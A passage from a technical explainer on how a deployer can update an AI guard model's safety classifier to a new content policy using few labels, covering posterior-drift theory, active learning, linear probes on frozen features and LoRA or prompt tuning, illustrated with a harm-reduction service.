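That last result is possible only because the first condition puts both probabilities on the same side of one half. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020), which extends the theory to smooth old label functions, states that the best classifiers for the two sets are then essentially the same. A safer-use question has $\eta_{\text{old}} = 1$ and $\eta_{\text{new}} = 0$, so the product is −1/4 and the condition fails. Even a general change in strictness fails it, since the probabilities for some items must cross one half. The model therefore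 suits a deployer whose old labels came from hurried annotators following the right policy, but not one whose policy has changed.

The rate is also little help in predicting how many labels a large model needs. With 4,096 features and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, halving the excess error would take $2^{2049}$ times as many labels. Useful estimates require stronger assumptions about the form of the policy change.

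### Adding a few terms to the old score

Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, allow the boundary to move, but only in a limited number of ways. They assume that

$$\log\frac{\eta_{\text{new}}(x)}{1-\eta_{\text{new}}(x)} = \log\frac{\eta_{\text{old}}(x)}{1-\eta_{\text{old}}(x)} + \theta_1 T_1(x) + \dots + \theta_k T_k(x).$$

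The log-odds under the new policy are the old log-odds plus $k$ correction terms. The deployer chooses the functions $T_1, \dots, T_k$ in advance and uses new labels only to estimate their coefficients $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, by logistic regression with the old log-odds held fixed. Correcting for prevalence is the special case where the only correction term is a constant.

Several policy edits fit this form. Adding a constant makes the classifier stricter or more lenient on all items, and adding one term per category adjusts each category separately. An exception needs a term that equals 1 for the items it covers and 0 for all others. If the guard model gives a safer-use question a score of 0.99, its log-odds are about 4.6, and a coefficient of −9.2 would lower the score to 0.01. A false cure with a score of 0.01 would need a coefficient of +9.2 to reach 0.99.

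The difficulty is in the function $T$. To use the safer-use term, the service must already be able to identify safer-use questions, which is most of the work for many policy edits. The old scores also must not be exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite and no finite correction can change the verdict.

When the terms are right, the number of labels depends on $k$ and not on the complexity of the original classifier. Maity and colleagues prove that the excess error is at most of order

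$$\left(r_m\sqrt{\log n} + \sqrt{k/n}\right)^{1+\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of new labels and $r_m$ is the error in estimating $\eta_{\text{old}}$ from $m$ old labels. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in general, apart from the logarithm. If $r_m$ is negligible, twice as many terms need twice as many labels for the same accuracy. The margin matters even more. For one term and an excess error of 1%, the formula gives on the order of 100 labels if $\alpha = 1$, but 10,000 if $\alpha$ is close to 0, which means that many items are borderline.

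Estimating even a single constant takes new labels. Maity and colleagues give the example of an old policy under which every label is a fair coin toss. Under the new policy, every item has the same unknown probability $p$ of being labeled harmful. To choose the better verdict, the deployer has to estimate $p$, and with $n$ new labels the error of that estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Near $p = 1/2$, 100 labels give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 10,000 give one of 0.5 points. More old data do not help, even if $p$ is still one half, because the deployer does not know that it is unchanged.

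They also tested the approach on medical records from the UK Biobank, predicting whether people would die within ten years. The old data came from 233,810 participants who identified as White and the new data from 10,699 who identified as Asian. The model kept 561 interaction effects from the old data and refitted only the 34 main effects. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 74.5% for the Asian participants, compared with 72.8% for the unadjusted old model and 70.1% for a model trained only on the new data. This is a milder change than a new policy, since death means the same thing in both groups.

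Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, move the old classifier's boundary, for instance by shifting or rotating it. With $p$ unknown parameters, the part of the error due to scarce new labels is of order $(p \log n / n)^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$. If no choice of parameters turns the old boundary into the new one, a further error term remains however many labels the deployer collects. To guard against this, they use half of the new labels to fit an adjusted classifier and another from scratch, and the other half to choose among those two and the unadjusted old classifier. A deployer could apply the same safeguard to any of the adjustments described here.

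### Learning only where the label flips

A deployer can learn where the new policy reverses the old one instead of learning the whole new policy from scratch. Let $g(x) = 1$ if the label of $x$ flips and 0 otherwise. The adapted classifier reverses the old verdict where it estimates that $g(x) = 1$ and keeps it elsewhere. If the old verdicts are right under the old policy, the adapted classifier is wrong only where its estimate of $g$ is wrong.

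Suppose the deployer has written down ten possible edits, each of which the new policy may or may not contain. That makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates for $g$. If one of them is exactly right, a standard argument gives the number of labels needed to find a good one:

1. Draw $n$ random items, label them under the new policy and discard every candidate that gets any of them wrong.
2. A candidate with an error of at least $\varepsilon$ survives with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
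3. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most $N e^{-\varepsilon n}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates.
4. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 1,024 candidates, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, this is $(6.93 + 3.00)/0.01$, or about 993 labels. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 69 labels. The assumption that one candidate is exactly right affects the count far more, as the following comparison shows.

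| What the deployer assumes about the new policy | Labels for 1% error at 95% confidence |
|---|---:|
| One of 1,024 candidates is exactly right | 993 |
| One of 1,048,576 candidates (20 possible edits) is exactly right | 1,686 |
| No candidate is exactly right, and the goal is to come within 1 point of the best of 1,024 | about 212,000 |
| Some linear head on 4,096 features is exactly right | on the order of 410,000 |

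The third figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. Sharper bounds are much lower when the best candidate is nearly right. The last figure is the VC dimension, 4,097, divided by the error, leaving out constants and logarithms. Such a head can fit any labels on 4,097 items in general position, so a perfect fit to fewer labels than that is not in itself evidence that the head has learned the policy. These are worst-case figures, and a head fitted on useful features may need far fewer labels. But they show how much a deployer gains by using the text of the policy to narrow the choice to a short list of edits.

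In practice, the old guard model also makes mistakes on the old policy. If the deployer compares its verdicts with new labels, some disagreements come from the policy change and others from these old errors, so no short list of edits will explain them all. Even a perfect $g$ would leave the old errors in place. The adapted classifier's error is at most the old classifier's error on the old policy plus the error of $g$.

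Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, study a closely related problem with a cheap labeler and an expensive one, such as a medical resident and a physician. Their algorithm learns a "difference classifier" that predicts where the two will disagree, and it sends those items to the expensive labeler. A deployer could use the old guard model as the cheap labeler and an annotator who knows the new policy as the expensive one.

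They found that the obvious version of this method introduces a bias that more data does not remove, because the cheap labeler's wrong answer enters the training data whenever the difference classifier misses a disagreement. They therefore require the difference classifier to miss very few disagreements, even if it sends more items than necessary to the expensive labeler. Learning a difference classifier that works on all items takes on the order of $v'/\varepsilon$ expensive labels, where $v'$ is the VC dimension of the possible difference classifiers. Their algorithm needs the difference classifier only on items whose final label is still in doubt. If those items are a tenth of traffic, learning it takes about a tenth as many expensive labels. But in the worst case, the method needs as many expensive labels as learning without the cheap labeler.

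### Rare clauses in a random sample

A candidate can meet the 1% error target and still fail on a whole clause of the policy. False cures make up 1% of the service's messages, so a candidate that caught one false cure in ten and was right about everything else would have an error of 0.9%. To rule out every candidate that misses more than one false cure in ten, the service would have to set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, which would raise the bound from 993 labels to about 9,930.

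Random sampling also finds examples slowly. The service would have to label about 1,000 random messages to get ten false cures, and 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. About 900 of the 1,000 would be benign under both policies. Those labels help rule out edits that change too much, but after the first hundred or so they add little information about what counts as a false cure.

### Choosing which items to label

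In active learning, the learner chooses which items a person labels next. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard example of finding an unknown threshold when labels contain no noise. To reach error $\varepsilon$, random sampling needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, while binary search needs only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A deployer whose new policy differs only in strictness could rank 1,000 messages by score, label the middle one and continue with the half that contains the threshold. Ten labels would find the threshold if the scores rank the messages correctly.

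A rare clause lacks the order that binary search requires. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes $n$ items, exactly one of which is positive, at an unknown position. Each negative answer eliminates only one position, so even the best strategy needs on the order of $n$ labels in the worst case to find the positive item.

The star number measures how severe this problem can be for a class of classifiers. It is the largest number of items for which the class contains a base classifier and, for each item, another classifier that differs from the base only on that item. Without noise, a learner choosing from a pool of existing items can match the logarithmic rate of binary search only if the star number is finite. The star number is finite for a threshold but infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features. Choosing which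 items to label is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to greatly reduce the number of labels needed to train an unconstrained linear head.

Wang and Dughmi also consider a learner that can write its own items. With two features, this restores the logarithmic rate for linear classifiers, because the learner can test points that are missing from the pool. Writing items does not help the learner find a short interval in an unknown place on a line, because it still has to hit the interval by luck. A deployer, unlike this learner, has the text of the policy, so it can write a message that promotes a false cure without waiting for one to arrive. On the line, one known point inside the interval is enough to find both ends by binary search. The older objection to invented items still applies, since they may look unnatural and differ from what users send.

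Disagreement among annotators reduces the advantage of active learning. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) proves that if the best available classifier has error rate $\eta$, then on some problems any active learner needs on the order of $v\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to come within $\varepsilon$ of that rate, where $v$ is the VC dimension. With $\eta$ = 5% and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, and ignoring constant factors, this is $25v$ labels, or 250 for $v = 10$ and about 102,000 for a linear head on 4,096 features.

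In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025), Hanneke proved that for every class of classifiers, active learning has a smaller leading term in the number of labels than random sampling, by a factor proportional to $\eta$. Earlier general results guaranteed a reduction only in restricted cases. The leading term dominates when the target $\varepsilon$ is very small, so the result doesn't guarantee that active learning will quickly find the first example of a rare clause.

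Active learning has often produced modest gains in practice. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that it improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling when labels were scarce. Data augmentation, which creates altered copies of labeled items, and semi-supervised learning, which also uses unlabeled items, gave improvements of up to 60%, and adding active learning to these methods still improved results further. These experiments addressed scarce labels in general, but a policy change gives the deployer extra information about which items to label.

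At the harm-reduction service, that clue is much more useful for the exception than for the new category. The old guard model flags 90 of every 1,000 messages, including all the safer-use questions. If the service labels 100 flagged messages, about 67 will be safer-use questions and 33 will be requests for sellers, the two kinds of message it has to tell apart. It would have to label about 1,100 randomly chosen messages to find as many safer-use questions.

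The false cures are among the 910 messages that the guard model lets through, but they are still only 1.1% of those messages. Finding ten by random sampling would take about 910 labels, almost as many as in unfiltered traffic. The service could instead search for words such as "cure" and "detox". If one result in five were a false cure, 50 labels would yield ten, but all ten would contain the words the service searched for.

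## Can a new head be fitted on the old model's features?

Fitting a new head can change how a guard model ranks messages, which moving the threshold cannot do. The deployer keeps the model's features, which are its internal numbers for each message, and trains a new head on them, using labels that follow the new policy. The model's other weights stay frozen.

### Fitting the head

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of features for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The deployer can read the features at any layer. The procedure has four steps:

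1. Run each newly labeled message through the frozen model and record the features at one layer, either those of the last token or the average over all tokens.
2. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the training messages.
3. Find the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that best match the labels, with a penalty on large weights.
4. Repeat this for other layers and penalties, and keep the combination that does best on labeled messages left out of the fitting.

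Let $h(x)$ be the features of message $x$, and let $\tilde{y}$ be 1 for harmful and −1 for allowed. Regularised logistic regression minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-\tilde{y}_i\,(w^\top h(x_i) + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

A ridge classifier replaces the logarithm with the squared error $(\tilde{y}_i - w^\top h(x_i) - b)^2$, and the resulting minimization problem has an exact solution. The penalty $\lambda$ matters with either loss because the head usually has more weights than the deployer has labels. Without the penalty, the head could fit those labels perfectly and still not learn the policy.

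Researchers call such a head a linear probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) gives a typical current recipe, which averages features over the user's message and fits a logistic regression on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts. Fitting a probe takes little compute. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained one on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 hours for training all of the model's weights on the same data. Most of the work is running the model once over the labeled items to record their features. If the deployer changes its policy again, it can reuse those features and only has to relabel the items and refit the probe.

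Guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe" already contain a head of this kind, since the difference between the two words' raw scores is a fixed weighted sum of the final layer's features. A new head uses different weights and may take its features from an earlier layer.

### Messages with identical features

If two messages have identical features, every head gives them the same score, however complex the head is. Let $p_z$ be the share of messages with features $z$ that are harmful under the new policy. The best possible head follows the majority at each $z$, so no head can have an error below

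$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\min(p_z,\, 1 - p_z)\big].$$

Suppose the harm-reduction service's guard model gives identical features to all 60 safer-use questions and all 30 requests for sellers. A new head must then flag all 90 or none, however many labels it is trained on. Flagging them all makes 60 errors and passing them all makes 30, so the best head lets every request for a seller through.

If the false cures also had the same features as the benign messages, the head with the fewest errors would flag nothing. It would make 40 errors in 1,000 messages, so its accuracy would be 96%, higher than the old classifier's 93%, but its recall would be zero.

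The problem is milder when two messages have similar but not identical features. Their scores can differ by at most $\lVert w \rVert \cdot \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert$, and the penalty keeps $\lVert w \rVert$ small. A head can still separate the messages, but it takes more labels to outweigh the penalty.

A linear head can also fail when the correct label depends on how features combine. For example, naloxone reverses an opioid overdose and nicotine patches help people stop smoking, but swapping the two treatments makes both claims false. If the features record only which treatment and which condition a message mentions, a linear head adds one number for the treatment and another for the condition. The scores of the two true claims then add up to the same total as the scores of the two false ones, so no threshold can separate true from false. A head that multiplies pairs of features can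 make this distinction.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) tested heads that multiply features on a task that depends on whether two tokens agree. Their AUROC (the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one) was 17 to 20 percentage points higher than that of linear heads. But a head that multiplies features freely has far more weights to learn, which is a drawback when new labels are scarce.

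### Why safe/unsafe training may merge features

Training a guard model only to separate safe from unsafe messages does not require it to distinguish one unsafe message from another. In the extreme case, called class collapse, every item in a class has the same features. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) studies this in supervised contrastive learning, a training method that pulls together the features of items with the same label and pushes apart those of items with different labels. The method's loss is at its minimum when every class has fully collapsed.

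They then asked how well a head on these features can tell two subclasses of one class apart, and proved that the error approaches its maximum of 1 as the amount of data grows. Their strict measure counts an item as correct only if the head makes the true subclass more probable than the other by a fixed factor. Under full collapse, the head gives both subclasses equal probability, so every item counts as an error. By ordinary accuracy, the head would do no better than guessing.

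Spreading the items of a class apart is not enough to fix this, because the loss stays the same if items within the class swap places. Training may therefore scatter safer-use questions and requests for sellers without separating the two groups. Chen and colleagues show two arrangements that both spread items out but differ by 35.4 points in how well a head can recover the subclasses. Adding loss terms that keep each subclass together improved recovery by 11.1 points on average across five data sets.

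Guard models such as Llama Guard learn to generate a verdict, not to minimise a contrastive loss, but *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) describes a similar loss of detail, called neural collapse, in ordinary supervised training. Neither form of collapse is inevitable. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) shows that models learn subclass features early in training, and that minimising the contrastive loss does not necessarily collapse those features on new data.

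The loss in performance can also be small in practice. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied a coefficient that raises the variance within each class. On an object-detection task, average precision was 53.21 with the coefficient at zero and 53.27 at the best setting. Too much variance lowered it to 51.47.

Earlier layers may keep distinctions that the last one drops, because only the last layer's features have to be in the form the verdict needs. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* proves that, in a simplified network with two classes of two subclasses each, the features that separate the subclasses survive just before the final layer but not after it. Jiao and Anderson found a smaller effect in Qwen3, a general-purpose model with no safe/unsafe training to cause a collapse. When they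 fitted a head at every layer, performance peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and fell to 79.0 at the last.

### How many labels good features save

When the features do contain the distinction, theory predicts large savings in labels. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider $T$ old tasks with $n_{\text{old}}$ labels each. Every input has $d$ numbers, but all the tasks depend on the same $k$ combinations of them. A model learns these combinations from the old tasks, and a new head then uses them for a new task with $n_{\text{new}}$ labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected excess error is at most of order

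$$\frac{k\,d}{n_{\text{old}}\,T} + \frac{k}{n_{\text{new}}}.$$

Learning the new task from scratch would give $d/n_{\text{new}}$. With 10,000 input numbers and 50 shared features, reusing the features cuts the number of new labels needed by a factor of 200, if there is enough old data to make the first term negligible.

Du and colleagues analyse squared error in predicting a number. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea to other kinds of heads and losses, including logistic regression. Their bound is of order

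$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\text{features}) + T\,C(\text{head})}{n_{\text{old}}\,T}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\text{head})}{n_{\text{new}}}},$$

where $C$ measures complexity and $\nu$ measures how diverse the old tasks are. The new labels have to pay only for the complexity of the head. For a linear head this is about $k$, but it can be lower still if the data lie close to a space with fewer dimensions. If only 20 known directions in a model's 4,096 features mattered, the worst-case figure of about 410,000 labels for an error of 1% would fall to about 2,100.

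Both results require task diversity, meaning that the old tasks together use every shared feature. For linear heads, Du and colleagues put the weights of the $T$ old heads side by side in a matrix $W$. They require the square of its $k$-th singular value to be at least of order $T/k$, so that the heads cover all $k$ directions about equally. Their main theorem also assumes at least twice as many tasks as shared features. In the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues, $\nu$ falls to zero if there is a direction that no old task uses, and more labels for the old tasks cannot make up for that.

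For example, a model might have one feature that records whether a message is about drugs and another that records whether the user wants to buy them or use them more safely. The old policy forbids both kinds of message, so its head has weights (1, 0). A model with a scrambled second feature would fit the old labels equally well, so the old training would not correct it.

A guard model trained only on safe and unsafe labels has learned a single task. Training on a taxonomy gives it more, since Du and colleagues note that the classes of one multi-class problem can serve as separate tasks if they are diverse enough. But a linear head with one output per category can cover at most as many directions as there are categories. Even with category labels, Llama Guard could learn its task without telling the service's two groups apart, because both fall under drugs.

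However, the theory does not prove that the distinction is missing. Guard models usually start as general language models, which learn to predict text, and the words that follow a question about dosage differ from those that follow a request for a dealer. Lee and Kondor call a direction in the features invisible to a set of heads if every head in the set gives it zero weight. The difference between buying and safer use may be invisible to all of the old heads and still be present in the features. A new head can use the difference if it is present, but no head can use it if training has erased it.

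### Layer Enhanced Classification

An early test on guard models had very encouraging results. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) introduced Layer Enhanced Classification, which fits a ridge classifier at each layer of a frozen model and looks for the best layer. They applied it to two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and to general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models. Their dataset had 5,000 messages, half of them safe. They kept about a third for testing and trained on 5 to 3,000 examples.

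The baselines for the heads were the verdicts of unmodified models, scored by F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. The smaller Llama Guard 3 scored 0.65, the larger one 0.71 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.82. The table shows results for the best middle layer of each model.

| Frozen model | Examples to beat both Llama Guards | Examples to beat GPT-4o | Maximum F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 5 | 15 | 0.95 |
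| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 15 | 55 | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 15 | 15 (55 in the paper's summary) | 0.96 |

For the smaller Llama Guard, a head on the final layer needed fewer examples than one on a middle layer to beat GPT-4o (only 15), but its maximum score was slightly lower, at 0.94.

These numbers are weak evidence of how many labels a new policy needs. The safe messages came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the unsafe ones from SALAD, a set of harmful prompts. A head could therefore score well by recognising the style of each collection instead of detecting harm. The unmodified models could not learn that shortcut, which makes the comparison uneven. The definition of harm also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment included no changed items.

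In a second experiment, closer to the service's problem, Sawtell and colleagues sorted the same messages into one safe class and 65 kinds of harm. Heads on the larger Llama Guard reached an F1 of 0.77, and those on the small Qwen model 0.73. Half of the messages were safe, which the heads could identify easily. If the safe class scored about 0.96, as in the simpler test, the 65 harmful classes averaged about 0.58 for Llama Guard. That is well above chance for so many classes, so safety training had not erased all the differences between kinds of harm. Some of the distinctions may still come from differences between the sources that SALAD combines.

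### Harder tests of probes

Later work confirms that easy data can make heads look better than they are. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that heads were close to perfect after 32 labels on several public safety sets, where the words alone often reveal the correct label. Wu and Wei then built six harder sets from pairs that share almost all their text. One pair consists of a question about which printer turns out passable "twenty pound notes" and the same question about "stage money".

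Their main measure is $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, which is 0.5 for guessing. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, they fitted the formula

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the model in billions of parameters, $D$ is the number of labels, $B$ is a constant for each model family and $E(N)$ is the floor that the error approaches with unlimited labels. Half of the distance to the floor takes $B/\sqrt{N}$ labels. This is about 1,200 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with $B$ = 3,400, but only about 130 for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with $B$ = 400. Covering 90% of the distance takes nine times as many.

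In practice, merged features appear as this floor on the error. Even with a million labels, the error was 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). A deployer with a small guard model may therefore gain more from a larger model's features than from more labels. A deployer with few labels should also prefer a simple head. On the 32-billion-parameter model, with fewer than about 9,100 labels, a head that read only the last token at one layer did better than one that read every token at every layer.

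Safer-use questions are a hard case because they sound like what the old policy forbids. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one data set also did not suit another. Those probes were not trained on the service's exception, so new labels might correct much of this, but the results show what a head learns without such labels.

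Other studies suggest that models do represent kinds of harm separately. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted probes for 55 subcategories of harm in two general-purpose models and reported high accuracy. However, each probe had only ten harmful prompts and had to distinguish them from ordinary safe prompts, not from other kinds of harm, so a single shared sense of harm could explain the result. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) removes this explanation by subtracting the shared harm direction from each category's own direction. What remained still affected whether models judged requests harmful and refused them.

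### Guard features compared with base-model features

Jiao and Anderson give the most direct evidence on what safety training does to features. They studied records of AI agents using software tools, including 180 pairs in which the messages and actions were identical and only the tool's description differed. In one pair, the unsafe version's description of a login tool no longer showed which field was for the password. Three guard models' own outputs distinguished the safe and unsafe versions no better than chance.

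The models' features still contained the distinction. Jiao and Anderson averaged the difference in features between the unsafe and safe records, then used that direction to rank the records in each held-out pair. The ranking was right for up to 94% of pairs in the guard models and up to 98% in the general models they came from. Making the same edit to a tool that the agent never used produced almost no signal, so the direction was not just detecting a vague description. The guard models had therefore kept most of the distinction, even though their verdicts did not reflect it, which is encouraging for a deployer who wants to add an exception. However, the 180 pairs covered only two narrow kinds of edit, and many policy changes are less uniform.

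The study also allows a comparison between a new head and a new threshold. On six agent-safety test sets, choosing a separate threshold for each set raised Qwen3Guard's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, from 38.4 to 54.4. A single linear head on the general Qwen3 model of the same size, fitted on the same training data, reached 80.7. New thresholds raised Llama Guard 3 from 52.2 to 60.9, while a head on its general counterpart reached 81.6. Both heads used the general models' features, so the gain combines the effects of a new head and different features.

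Each of the six test sets follows its own safety policy. When Jiao and Anderson fitted the Qwen3 head on five sets and tested it on the sixth, the average fell from 80.7 to 62.6, and the result on TraceSafe fell from 77.5 to 41.7. A head fitted on frozen features therefore still needs labels from the new setting. The sets also differ in their tools and format, so only part of the fall is due to policy.

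Updating the model's weights as well sometimes gives better results. In this study, a plain head scored 3.5 to 4.2 points lower than full training, but combining features from several layers removed most of that difference. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), a fully trained model beat linear heads on every benchmark, even though the heads used features from all layers. The heads also had to be trained separately for each criterion, and that study excluded criteria with fewer than 100 examples.

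None of these experiments keeps the messages fixed, changes only the definition of harm and refits the head. Wu and Wei come closest, by pairing the same content with two different policy clauses, only one of which it breaks. But they include the clause in the input, so they use one head for all the clauses and don't refit it. The deployer still has to measure whether a particular guard model's features can support a particular exception.

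The measurement would take the harm-reduction service little work, because 100 labeled flags would include dozens of safer-use questions and dozens of requests for sellers. The service can fit a head on most of the flags, test it on the rest, and repeat with a different part held out each time, using features from several layers of both the guard model and its base model. If the head does well on the base model's features but no better than chance on the guard's, safety training has probably removed the distinction. Including questions and requests that name the same drugs makes it harder for the head to succeed using drug names alone.

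The service would apply this head only to messages that the old model flags. If the head classified 90% of each group correctly, it would keep the flag on 27 of the 30 requests for sellers and wrongly keep it on 6 of the 60 safer-use questions. Precision would rise from 33% to 82% and F1 from 46% to 74%, but recall would fall from 75% to 68%.

Detecting false cures requires a second head, fitted on messages that the old model lets through. If a keyword search supplies the examples, that head may learn only the keywords. Including labeled benign messages with the same keywords, such as a question about getting a place at a detox clinic, would push it to learn the content of the claim.

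## What can fine-tuning on a few new labels achieve?

A new head can use only the distinctions that the frozen features still contain. Fine-tuning also changes the layers that produce the features, so it can separate two kinds of message that the old guard model did not distinguish. But the same update can change verdicts on messages that should be treated the same under both policies. With few labels, the result depends on how much of the model the deployer allows training to change and which old examples the deployer mixes with the new ones.

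### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompt tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. For each batch of newly labeled messages, it computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves that weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A deployer who fully fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on only 100 labels is adjusting 8 billion numbers.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the old weights as they are and trains a correction beside them. If $W$ is a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer uses

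$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The number $r$ is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% as many. Training starts with every entry of $B$ at zero, so the adapted model begins with exactly the old verdicts.

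Prompt tuning leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers before processing it. Prompt tuning puts a few extra lists in front of the message and trains those. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) used ten extra lists of 8,192 numbers each, or 81,920 trained numbers in all, with PaLM 62B, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters.

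With LoRA or prompt tuning, a deployer can store one small file for each policy and go back to the old classifier by removing the file.

### Why few labels favour small updates

A large model can fit 100 labels in a vast number of ways, most of which give wrong verdicts on other messages. A small update rules many of these out, both because it has fewer trainable weights and because its form is restricted. Rank-16 LoRA on a single matrix still has about 1,300 trainable weights per label, but it can respond to only 16 combinations of the layer's 4,096 inputs.

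Full fine-tuning can also damage good features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) use a simple linear model to explain how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. As a small numerical example, suppose each item has two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model combines them into one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the head multiplies that feature by $v$. The correct score is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the old training left good features, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. In all of the new training examples, $x_2$ happens to be zero.

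- Fitting only the head gives $v = 2$, which is right for every item.
- Fine-tuning everything in very small steps, with the head starting at zero, moves $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2. They stop at about 1.25 and 1.60. No training example involves $x_2$, so $b_2$ stays at 1. The model is now right on all the training examples but multiplies $x_2$ by 1.25 instead of 2.
- Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning starts from $v = 2$. The training error is already zero, so the features stay as they were.

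Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. They also used each method to train image classifiers, on training sets of 20,000 to over a million images, and tested them both on images similar to the training data and on different ones, such as photographs when the training images were sketches.

| Method | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on different images |
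|---|---:|---:|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On one of the data sets, fitting the head first made the later change in the features about 20 times smaller. Stopping training early was not a substitute, since full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% even when the stopping point was chosen using the different images themselves.

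A guard model that keeps its old output words starts with a working head, so fine-tuning should distort its features less than if the head were random. But that head is wrong on every item whose label the new policy changes, and those items produce the largest training updates. If the deployer fits the head first, it can learn as much of the policy change as the features allow, leaving less for fine-tuning to correct. The correct label for an image never changed in these experiments, so they don't show how much fitting the head first helps with concept shift.

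### Learning a policy from 80 examples

Mozes and colleagues reported an early and very optimistic result. They wanted small organisations to be able to build a classifier for their own policy within a day. They used 15 annotation schemes: five for offensive dialogue, seven for unhealthy news comments and three for neutral answers to controversial questions. For each scheme, they tuned a prompt on 10 to 2,000 examples, half of them positive, and averaged the results of three random draws. For ten of the schemes, they could compare their results with those of BERT, an older and much smaller language model that earlier researchers had fully fine-tuned on 24,000 messages or about 44,000 comments.

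| Task | Measure | BERT, all examples | PaLM 62B, 80 examples | PaLM 62B, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensive messages written to fool a classifier | F1 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Offensive messages in longer conversations | F1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Hostile comments | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Sarcastic comments | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Dismissive comments | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

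With 80 examples, PaLM did better than BERT on five of the ten schemes, worse on four and equally well on one. T5 XXL, a smaller model with 11 billion parameters, mostly failed with that few examples. Its F1 on the messages written to fool a classifier was 0.18 with 80 examples and 0.91 with 2,000.

The figure of 80 understates the labeling required. For the dialogue and comment schemes, Mozes and colleagues used another 500 labeled examples to decide which version of each tuned prompt to keep. The 80 examples were also evenly balanced, and to build a similar set, the harm-reduction service would have to label about 4,000 random messages to find 40 false cures. PaLM was a general model that had not been trained on an earlier policy. The experiment shows that a large model can learn some definitions from few examples, but it doesn't show how easily a new definition can replace an earlier one.

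### Adding old examples to five new ones

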